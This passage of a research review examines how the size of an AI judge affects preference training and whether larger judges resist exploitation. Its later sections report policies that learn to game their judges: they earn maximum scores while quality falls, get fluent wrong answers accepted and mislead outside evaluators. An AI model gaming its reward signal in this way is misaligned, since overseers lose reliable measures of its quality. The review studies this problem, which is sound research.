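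### Using the judge's confidence

If a judge's mistakes fall mostly on close pairs, dropping the labels it is least sure of should remove many of those mistakes. Filtering cannot do this for random flips, which are equally common on clear and close pairs. When Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the correct label had a probability above about 80 percent, the policies improved under both kinds of noise that depended on the difference in quality, even though the filter removed more than half the data. It did not help with random flips. But their filter used the gold model's scores, which a developer would not have.

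Afzali and colleagues used the small judge's own scores instead. They trained some policies on all of its labels for Anthropic's conversations and others on only the 30 percent with the largest score differences. These figures give the share of prompts on which the policy beat its supervised starting point, averaged over the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and the two combined.

| Judge and policy | Human labels | All of the judge's labels | Most confident 30% |
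|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M and OPT-1.3B | 65.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 60.8% | 66.9% |

Training on less than a third of the labels, with the judge's doubtful ones filtered out, worked better than training on all of them. This would make sense if the doubtful labels contained most of the judge's mistakes. But pairs with a clear winner may be better training material even when every label is correct, so the result does not show how many mistakes the filter removed.

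This finding led Afzali and colleagues to the weighted version of the judge method mentioned earlier. The weight for each pair is

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

$s_w$ and $s_l$ are the judge's scores for the winner and loser. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ is the chance that the label is right, so $C$ equals $1-2e$ for that pair. The weight is the fraction of the signal that remains after the judge's errors, and a label no better than a coin flip gets a weight of zero.

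Robust DPO instead applies one error rate to every pair, and it did not improve on ordinary DPO with these judges' labels. With an assumed rate of 10 percent, its average score over three datasets was 55.5 percent for OPT-13B and 74.6 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 57.9 and 74.8 percent for ordinary DPO. Adding confidence weights to robust DPO raised the averages to 62.7 and 77.3 percent. Some of that increase came from better labels, since the weighted version also used a more accurate way of training the judge. The assumed error rate may also have been too low, as the small judges disagreed with human labels far more than 10 percent of the time.

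## What changes when the judge assesses new outputs throughout training?

Judge size can matter much more when the judge stays in use throughout training. When the judge labeled the data only once, policies trained with PaLM 2 L and PaLM 2 XS were nearly equal. When Guo and colleagues used the same two sizes as live judges for the same kind of task, an automatic evaluator strongly favored the policy trained with L. A larger experiment on story writing also found big gains from using bigger judges. But size made little difference in two experiments that gave the judge written criteria for each prompt.

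### Why the judge meets unfamiliar outputs

A live judge assesses text generated after researchers measured its agreement with people. This is true whether it compares pairs, as in online DPO, or rates one response at a time. As the policy changes, its outputs become less like the responses used to measure that agreement.

Some of the change in the policy reflects the judge's preferences. When Guo and colleagues told their judge to favor answers that were "helpful and very short", the policy's average response shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40. The judge's unintended preferences can affect the policy in the same way.

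The pairs may also be harder to judge. Two responses from one policy are often closer in quality than responses from two different models. To see how this could affect the PaLM 2 judges, suppose a judge perceives the true difference in quality, $d$, plus a random error with standard deviation $\tau$. Its accuracy is then

$$a = \Phi(d/\tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The earlier estimates put accuracy at 90 percent for L and 68 percent for XS. If the differences in quality were half as large, L would be right 74 percent of the time and XS 59 percent. XS would then need 6.7 times as many pairs as L to provide the same signal, up from 4.9 times. Closer pairs weaken both judges, but they hurt the smaller one more.

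### Three PaLM 2 judges in online DPO

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS policies to summarize Reddit posts, each with a live judge of one of three sizes. Google's Gemini Pro then compared each policy's summaries with those of four other models. The table shows how often it preferred the summaries from the policy trained with a live judge.

| Opponent | XS judge | S judge | L judge |
|---|---|---|---|
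| Supervised starting point | 82.3% | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| DPO on fixed human labels | 35.8% | 46.7% | 82.1% |
| RLAIF | 41.3% | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| RLHF | 50.4% | 63.9% | 87.5% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that the policy trained with L would win 81 to 89 percent of direct comparisons with the one trained with XS, depending on which shared opponent is used to compare them. The same calculation gave 53.5 percent for the fixed-label experiment by Lee and colleagues.

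Most of the gain came between S and L, whereas agreement with annotators had risen 11 points from XS to S and only 4 from S to L. A live judge also labels many pairs. Guo and colleagues saw the policy's behavior change visibly after about 2,000 steps, or roughly 256,000 samples, and most random errors should cancel out over that many. The remaining gap between judges is therefore probably due more to systematic errors, which more labels do not remove.

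Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 come from the same company, so the evaluator may share some of the large judge's biases. But human ratings also favored the large judge. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave summaries an average of 3.95 for the policy trained with L, 3.41 for the policy trained with XS and 3.38 for the RLHF policy. Online DPO with the large judge also produced longer summaries, which both people and models tend to prefer. At equal lengths, people still rated that policy above those trained with RLHF, RLAIF and fixed-data DPO. This check did not include the policy trained with XS, so length may explain part of the gap between the L and XS policies.

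The live judge's direct feedback, as well as the new outputs, helps explain why judge size mattered so much more than in the fixed-label experiment. In that experiment, a small reward model learned from the judge's labels and then scored the policy's new responses. Guo and colleagues tested this arrangement by running online DPO with their RLAIF reward model in place of the live judge. The policy beat ordinary RLAIF but won less than 30 percent of comparisons with the policy trained by the live judge. Both policies received feedback on new outputs, so the difference came from the source of that feedback, and a small reward model can fail to pass on much of what the policy could have learned from a large judge.

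A small judge that assesses new outputs during training can improve a policy larger than itself. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, a PaLM 2 S policy trained with an XS judge beat its starting point in 77 percent of comparisons and beat a policy trained on fixed human labels in 59 percent. Guo and colleagues argue that this works because comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one. But an S policy trained with the L judge did far better, winning 92 and 89 percent of the corresponding comparisons.

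### Direct scores from a small judge

How a small judge delivers its feedback can matter as much as its size. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 XS rate each new summary directly, using the 1-to-10 method described earlier. People preferred the resulting policy to its starting point 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge's preferences. When people compared the two policies with each other, they preferred the one trained on direct ratings 60 percent of the time. Both differences are statistically significant.

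The 74 percent is also slightly above the 71 percent for a reward model trained on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. The difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that removing the reward model can make up for using a much smaller judge. On helpfulness, ratings given during training by a model identical to the starting policy led to a win rate of 66 percent, compared with 63 percent for PaLM 2 L's labels and a reward model.

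Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement: the policy learns from the judge itself rather than from a reward model trained to imitate it, and there is no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. Using ratings also avoids position bias, which was especially strong in PaLM 2 XS.

A later experiment supports the idea that ratings themselves help. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's scores agreed with people more consistently than its choices between two responses did. The researchers used live scores to weight the policy's own responses during supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-4 Turbo rated the results above those of online DPO with AI preferences. Some of that gain may come from the training method. Lee and colleagues used only the smallest PaLM 2 model for live ratings, to save computation, so their experiment does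 not show how much a larger judge would have helped.

### A sweep of judge sizes in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues tested live judges on story writing, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the judges on about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, which a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator had labeled. Each judge was then used to train a policy through online DPO for about 460 steps. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, so the judges had to compare model-written stories after learning from human-written ones. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and pairs with conflicting verdicts were discarded.

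Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories. The gold evaluator compared these samples, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A policy with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64 percent, and a lead of 200 to 76 percent. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that give a verdict without reasoning first:

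| Judge | Average of the five best samples | Peak rating | Step at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | 1488 | 420 |
| 8B | 1513 | 1549 | 460 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1719 | 430 |

The policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge peaked 231 points above the one trained with the 4-billion judge, which implies a win rate of 79 percent. So increasing the judge's size can keep improving the policy well beyond the policy's size. Judge size had a less regular effect when judges reasoned before their verdict. Among those judges, the 8-billion model led to a slightly higher peak (1507) than the 14-billion one (1451).

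Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy, judge size and judge type. In the fit for verdict-only judges, each doubling of judge size goes with a gain of about 136 points in the average of the five best samples, and each doubling of policy size with a gain of about 176. These are averages over a sparse set of runs. Between the judges with 4 and 14 billion parameters, the average of the five best samples rose by 163 points, or about 90 per doubling. This is below the 136 points fitted over the whole range, so the gains per doubling were probably larger among smaller judges.

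A larger judge can partly substitute for a larger policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 1630 when trained with the 14-billion judge, close to the 1645 of an 8-billion policy trained with a 4-billion judge. This could be useful to a developer because the judge runs only during training, while the policy runs for every user request.

Training the judge also made a large difference. In a separate set of comparisons, a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge produced a peak rating of 476 off the shelf and 961 after training. This gap is about twice the one between the trained 4- and 14-billion-parameter judges, although ratings from separate sets are not on exactly the same scale.

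### How far the story results can be trusted

Raychev and colleagues trained one policy in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. Their uncertainty estimates cover only the ratings, and even these are wide. When they compared the two types of judge at the same size, the 95 percent interval for the difference in peak ratings usually spanned about 170 points or more. The 61-point difference between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges could therefore be due to chance, though the 231-point difference between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter judges is less likely to be.

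More seriously, the gold evaluator also supplied the judges' training labels. A larger judge may be better at reproducing that evaluator's preferences, including its mistakes, and pass them on to the policy. The policy's rating would then rise even if readers saw no improvement. The judges, policies and evaluator all come from the Qwen3 family, which makes shared preferences more likely.

The results may depend on the evaluator. Raychev and colleagues had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges and with reasoning judges. The original ratings implied that the verdict-only policies would win about 75 percent of these comparisons, but they won 42 of 80, or 52.5 percent (95 percent interval, 42 to 63 percent). This check compared types of judge, so it does not contradict the effect of size, but the gap between judge sizes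 has not had the same check.

High ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. In the run where 94 percent of stories shared an opening line, the policy and its verdict-only judge each had 4 billion parameters. The gold evaluator compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not penalize a policy for starting nearly every story the same way, though a reader who asked for several stories would notice.

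The human ratings collected by Guo and colleagues make it less likely that the benefit of a large live judge appears only when a model evaluates the outputs. But the ratings cover a different task and an older model family, so they cannot show how much of the 231-point gap human readers would see.

### Two experiments in which size hardly mattered

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, obtained their best policy with one of the smallest judges they tried. In their method, one Qwen3-8B model both answers prompts and writes a rubric (a short list of weighted criteria) for each prompt. A separate, fixed judge scores each answer against the rubric, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on those scores. Every 50 steps, training switches between answering and rubric writing. The rubric writer is rewarded when its criteria lead the judge to score a recent answer above one from 20 to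 100 steps earlier, on the assumption that the policy has improved since.

Li and colleagues tested judges from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and measured the policies on twelve benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and open-ended questions. The last column excludes the two coding benchmarks.

| Qwen3 judge | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy, twelve benchmarks | Policy, without coding |
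|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1% | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| 1.7B | 46.0% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| 4B | 61.6% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| 8B | 59.5% | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| 14B | 67.6% | 69.0% | 67.6% |
| 32B | 66.5% | 67.7% | 67.9% |

The judge's accuracy tripled over this range, while the policies' average scores stayed within three points of each other and showed no trend. The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge led mostly because of its coding scores. Without the two coding benchmarks, all six policies average between 66.7 and 67.9 percent, and the one trained with the largest judge has a slight lead. The results are better evidence that judge size made little difference than that a small judge was best.

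Li and colleagues suggest that a larger judge can make sense of vague criteria, so rubrics could be less precise. They did not test this directly. The small differences between policies may just be variation between runs, since changing unrelated settings moved the average by similar amounts.

The benchmarks may also be poor at detecting differences between judges. The smallest judge scored about as well as random guessing on RewardBench 2, where most questions offer four responses, yet the policy trained with it did better than the one trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. Many of the twelve benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning that Qwen3-8B already had. On grade-school mathematics, for example, every policy scored between 95.7 and 95.9 percent. A bad enough training signal can still lower the average score, which fell to 59.7 percent when a conventional reward model replaced the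 rubrics and judge.

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used only much larger judges. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with rubrics they had written and fixed beforehand, and changed only the judge that decided whether each response met each criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a proprietary model from Anthropic, was one of the judges and also the evaluator in all of these runs.

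| Judge during training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3, 235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three judges improved the policy, and on most measures the improvement was larger than the differences between judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not produce the best policy on any measure, even though it also did the grading. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Sonnet rewarded longer responses during training, so more of the policy's answers hit the length limit.

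This result is weak evidence about small judges, because the smallest judge tested had 32 billion parameters. Total parameter counts also exaggerate the difference between the two Qwen3 judges, because the 235-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 32-billion-parameter model. The Tulu 3 experiment, which used fixed labels, also found little difference among judges that were all large.

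### Can written criteria replace a larger judge?

Both experiments gave the judge a rubric, which could explain why size mattered so little. A good rubric can turn a hard judgment into a simple check. One prompt in *EVOLM* asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. An untrained rubric writer produced five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the response "correctly uses a method to find the maximum area". The judge needs to understand the mathematics to apply that criterion. After training, the rubric writer put 80 percent of the weight on one criterion, which stated that the correct answer was 144, so a small judge only has to look for that number to apply it.

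Li and colleagues also tested how much judges of different sizes benefit from better rubrics. They kept the trained rubric writer fixed and compared its criteria with those of an untrained Qwen3-8B model.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, untrained rubrics | RewardBench 2, trained rubrics | JudgeBench, untrained rubrics | JudgeBench, trained rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2% | 46.0% | 36.6% | 44.4% |
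| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 62.4% | 49.3% | 63.4% |

On RewardBench 2, the small judge with trained rubrics was more accurate than the larger judge with untrained rubrics, even though the larger judge is nearly five times its size. But the larger judge gained more from the trained rubrics, so the gap between the two grew from 13.5 to 16.4 points on RewardBench 2 and from 12.7 to 19.0 on JudgeBench. Trained rubrics slightly lowered the accuracy of an older 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge on RewardBench 2.

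This weakens the simplest version of the explanation, that a rubric makes a small judge as good as a large one. A rubric could still make a small judge accurate enough to train a good policy, even if more accuracy would add little. The policy results in *EVOLM* are consistent with that explanation, but we would also expect them if the benchmark scores barely depended on the quality of the judge.

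*QUBRIC* provides better evidence that criteria can matter more than the choice among large judges. Zhang and colleagues rewrote broad training prompts as specific scenarios, so the rubrics could list what a good answer should contain. With the same 235-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 76.5 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts when trained with the rewritten prompts and their rubrics, and 68.6 with the original prompts and rubrics written for those. Policies trained with the three judges in the earlier table differed by only 1.5 points on the same benchmark, though a newer evaluator was used to score them.

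Zhang and colleagues also checked whether specific criteria lead to more consistent verdicts. For example, "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" gives the judge the fact to look for, while "provides a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate. They measured how well four judges agreed with a fifth using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Average kappa was 0.72 for criteria that contained the needed facts and 0.61 for those that did not. Only 59 of the 5,386 criteria lacked those facts, and all the judges were large, so the comparison doesn't show that specific criteria narrow the gap between small and large judges.

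When a larger model writes the rubric, a small judge also relies on that model's abilities, so the judge's parameter count understates what it takes to produce the training signal. In *EVOLM*, an 8-billion-parameter model worked out the answer of 144 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. In *QUBRIC*, the 235-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics, drawing on responses from four strong models. If the rubric writer gets the answer wrong, the judge may reward the wrong answer every time.

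Rubrics may also help less where quality is a matter of taste. Even after training, only 19 percent of the criteria in *EVOLM* contained a specific value to look for, and Li and colleagues note that the effect is clearest on tasks with steps that can be checked. When a message came from someone overwhelmed by dread, the judge using the trained rubric still had to decide whether the reply was empathetic. Raychev and colleagues used story writing, which is also a matter of taste, and gave their judges no criteria beyond following the prompt. This may be one reason why judge size mattered more in their experiment, but the experiment also differed in its judges' training, its evaluator and its method of updating the policy.

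To separate these causes, researchers would need to train policies with small and large judges on the same fixed rubrics, and again without rubrics. *EVOLM* covered small judges, but its rubrics changed along with the judge. *QUBRIC* held the rubrics fixed but used only large judges.

A large model can also guide a small judge during training instead of writing criteria in advance. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments while another copy of Haiku scores them. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 gives the judge written feedback to improve its scoring. The researchers treat training on Opus's own scores as the upper limit on performance, but consider it impractical for routine training. They measure success by how much the written feedback narrows the gap between the small judge alone and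 that upper limit, and by how few assessments it requires from Opus.

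## Does a larger judge resist a policy that learns to please it?

Policies usually take longer to fool a larger judge, and they lose less quality while learning to please it. But in the longest runs, policies exploited judges of every size that scored answers without reasoning first. A judge's model family and training can matter as much as its size.

### A formula for overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a policy's quality changes as training moves it away from its starting point. They used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each of which had learned from 90,000 pairs. These reward models scored every new output, so they acted as live judges. The policy's score from the gold model rose and then fell, following the curve

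$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate declines as the policy moves further away. Setting the derivative to zero gives the distance at which quality peaks and the height of the peak:

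$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

The size of the reward model hardly affected $\alpha$, but $\beta$ fell steadily as size increased. If $\alpha$ is 1, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak in quality from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79, or by about a third.

The two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality, so quality keeps rising with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the later decline in quality mostly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.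 On this reading, a larger reward model is mainly better at handling unfamiliar responses, which could help explain why judge size mattered more with live judges than with fixed labels.

With fewer than about 2,000 preference pairs, reward models of every size barely beat chance, so more parameters could not make up for too little data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends limiting how far the policy moves, measured by KL divergence, to an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, because moving further risks overoptimization.

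The formula also fits DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score and found that they had the same relationship with distance. Smaller policies and those kept closer to the reference model relied more on simple features such as length.

### Small policies and frozen judges

Wang tested prompted judges on grade-school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward came from the probability they gave to "Yes, the answer is correct". Wang trained the policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each problem and learns from how their rewards compare. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33 and 61 percent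 of held-out problems before this training.

Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 percent of correct answers at the start, then tracked the percentage of wrong answers it accepted. The fooled share is the rise in that percentage divided by the percentage of wrong answers the judge rejected at the start, so it reaches 100 percent when the judge accepts every wrong answer. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 16 percent of wrong answers to accepting 47 percent. That is a rise of 31 points out of a possible 84, or a fooled share of 37 percent.

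| Judge for the 0.5B policy | Fooled share, steps 101 to 150 | Steps to reach 30% fooled | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98% | 14 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 82% | 17 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37% | 49 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 83% | 19 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67% | 23 | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 99% | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 85% | 17 | 21% |

The larger judge had the lower fooled share in all three families, though the OLMo-2 difference was only borderline significant. The policy's accuracy also held up better with larger judges. But even with the best judge, the policy only stayed at its starting accuracy of 33 percent. Across the 12 combinations of judge and policy that Wang tested, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level.

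Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31.

To test whether the judges were responsible for the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95 percent interval, 1.3 to 9.6), whereas none of the judges had produced a detectable gain. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no detectable gain even with correct-answer rewards, so the judges don't explain why it failed to improve. But its accuracy ended at 32 percent with those rewards and at 9 percent with the smallest Qwen judge, so its decline can be attributed to the judges.

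### Differences between judges of similar size

Model family mattered about as much as size. Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fooled share ranged from 37 percent for Qwen to 85 percent for OLMo-2. This 48-point difference is slightly larger than the 44-point difference between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge did no better than the 3-billion-parameter judges from the other two families.

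Judges can also differ in the direction of their errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had several models check responses to medical prompts against written criteria, then compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models. A 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI agreed with the vote on 90 percent of criteria, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed on 62 percent. In nearly all of its errors, the Qwen3 model gave credit where the majority gave none, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

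Training a judge for its task can also matter more than its size. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used judges that could see the correct answer. They found that policies exploited a general-purpose judge with 7 billion parameters but never a 0.5-billion-parameter judge trained to check answers.

### The judge's ability or its gap to the policy

Researchers disagree about whether the judge's own ability or the gap in ability between the judge and the policy determines how quickly the policy learns to exploit the judge. If the gap matters most, developers will need better judges every time their policies improve, but if the judge's own ability matters most, a good judge could also supervise stronger policies.

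Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, then fell while its reward kept rising. When the policy was trained on true rewards instead, its accuracy peaked at 77.3 percent.

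They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, and the policy exploited it sooner. This could be due to the gap or to the judge's own ability, because weakening the judge changes both. The experiment also kept the same judge model, so it didn't directly test the effect of size.

Kenton and colleagues propose debate as a remedy. The policy also plays a critic, which argues against each solution before the judge decides. This raised peak accuracy to 74.7 percent and delayed its decline by many steps. With the weakened judge, letting the policy reply to the critic brought accuracy close to what the standard judge had reached with a single critique. A capable policy's arguments can partly compensate for a weak judge. However, the researchers had to limit the length of critiques because critics without a limit also learned to exploit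 the judge.

To separate the two explanations, Wang compared settings in which the weaker judge had the larger lead over its policy. The measure of a judge's ability was AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Its lead was then

$$\text{lead} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

where accuracy is the policy's at the start. Wang chose two comparisons before running the experiments that completed them:

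| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps to reach 50% fooled | Fooled share, steps 101 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
| A | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |
| B | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| B | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its policy gave way sooner, 3.5 times sooner in comparison A, and ended up with a higher fooled share. If the lead determined how long a judge held out, this judge should have lasted at least as long as the other. The better judge held out longer and was fooled less, even though it faced the stronger policy.

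Experiments that change only the policy also give little support to the gap explanation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the reward model overestimated both by almost the same amount. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They measured how often all three frontier models rejected a criterion that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. In the medical domain, that rate started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points for all three policies.

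These results may not hold for much stronger policies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formula may fail for policies that can.

### Why 12 settings cannot settle it

Across all 12 of Wang's settings, the fooled share had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with its lead. The judge's own ability may therefore be the better predictor, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. The two measures are closely related, because the lead is a transformed AUC minus a constant for each policy. With only two policies, the measures differ only in how far they shift one policy's settings relative to the other's. The settings also share judges and policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent experiments would.

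The difference between a judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy may not capture the gap that Kenton and colleagues have in mind, because AUC measures how well the judge recognizes correct answers, while accuracy measures how well the policy produces them. Comparing the policy's accuracy with the judge's own accuracy on the same problems would be more direct, but Wang did not record that for most of the judges.

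Kenton and colleagues' claim is about judges weaker than the policy, but in 11 of the 12 settings the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It reached a fooled share of 30 percent after 18 steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with the same policy took 17. But the Qwen3 judge could solve 58.5 percent of the problems, nearly as many as the policy, so it was smaller but not much weaker.

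A better test would pair each of several judges with each of several policies, including policies that solve far more problems than the judge. For now, the evidence favors the judge's own ability as the explanation when the judge is at least as strong as the policy, but it does not settle the case where the policy is stronger.

### Longer training

Wang's runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step, so the shortest gave a policy 9,600 answers to learn from. In some runs, the share of answers that fooled the judge had not settled by the end. It was still rising for the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, and the best Qwen judge might also have accepted more wrong answers in a longer run.

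Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 answers per step, more than a hundred times as many answers in total. They fine-tuned Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on scores from gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model, then used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions. Gpt-oss-120b also served as the gold evaluator.

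When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, larger ones generally raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline that followed. By the end of training, though, the policies had learned to exploit judges of every size. Most received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent this. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge written criteria from gpt-oss-120b made it agree more closely with the gold evaluator but did not prevent the exploitation either.

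So a larger judge lets a developer train longer before quality suffers, but this helps only if the developer can tell when to stop. The developer can't tell from the training judge's scores, which keep rising. That takes an independent measure of quality, which is usually hard to get for tasks that need a judge.

A much better judge can postpone the decline past the end of a run. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 on an outside health benchmark, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, so this comparison is based on the judges' quality rather than their size. Even with the better judge, evaluators who did not see the grading criteria preferred the original model's answers to the trained policy's. The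 better judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria omitted important qualities such as conciseness.

### Judges that reason first

Liu and colleagues also trained judges to reason before scoring, using gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as examples, and this seemed at first to solve the problem. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies' gold scores peaked higher than with its non-reasoning counterpart and then fell less. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, and they climbed steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

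But as mentioned earlier, the policies earned these high scores with answers no user would want. The best-scoring policy also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred its answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time on a creative writing benchmark. This policy had 8 billion parameters and trained with a judge of only 4 billion, yet it misled evaluators that had played no part in rewarding it. The rising gold scores therefore do not show that reasoning judges resist exploitation.

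The reasoning judges may have shared some of the gold evaluator's weaknesses, since they had learned to imitate its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, gold scores fell in the usual way. But GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the judges, so some of the weaknesses must be more general.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, no matter how intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. No experiment can prove this for every judge, but Liu and colleagues' results are what we would expect if it were true.

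### Can a larger judge catch what a smaller one missed?

A developer could train with a small, cheap judge and use a larger one to check the results. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested how well larger judges catch the mistakes of a policy that has learned to please a smaller one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems without showing its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on those verdicts with DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to other judges.

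| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |

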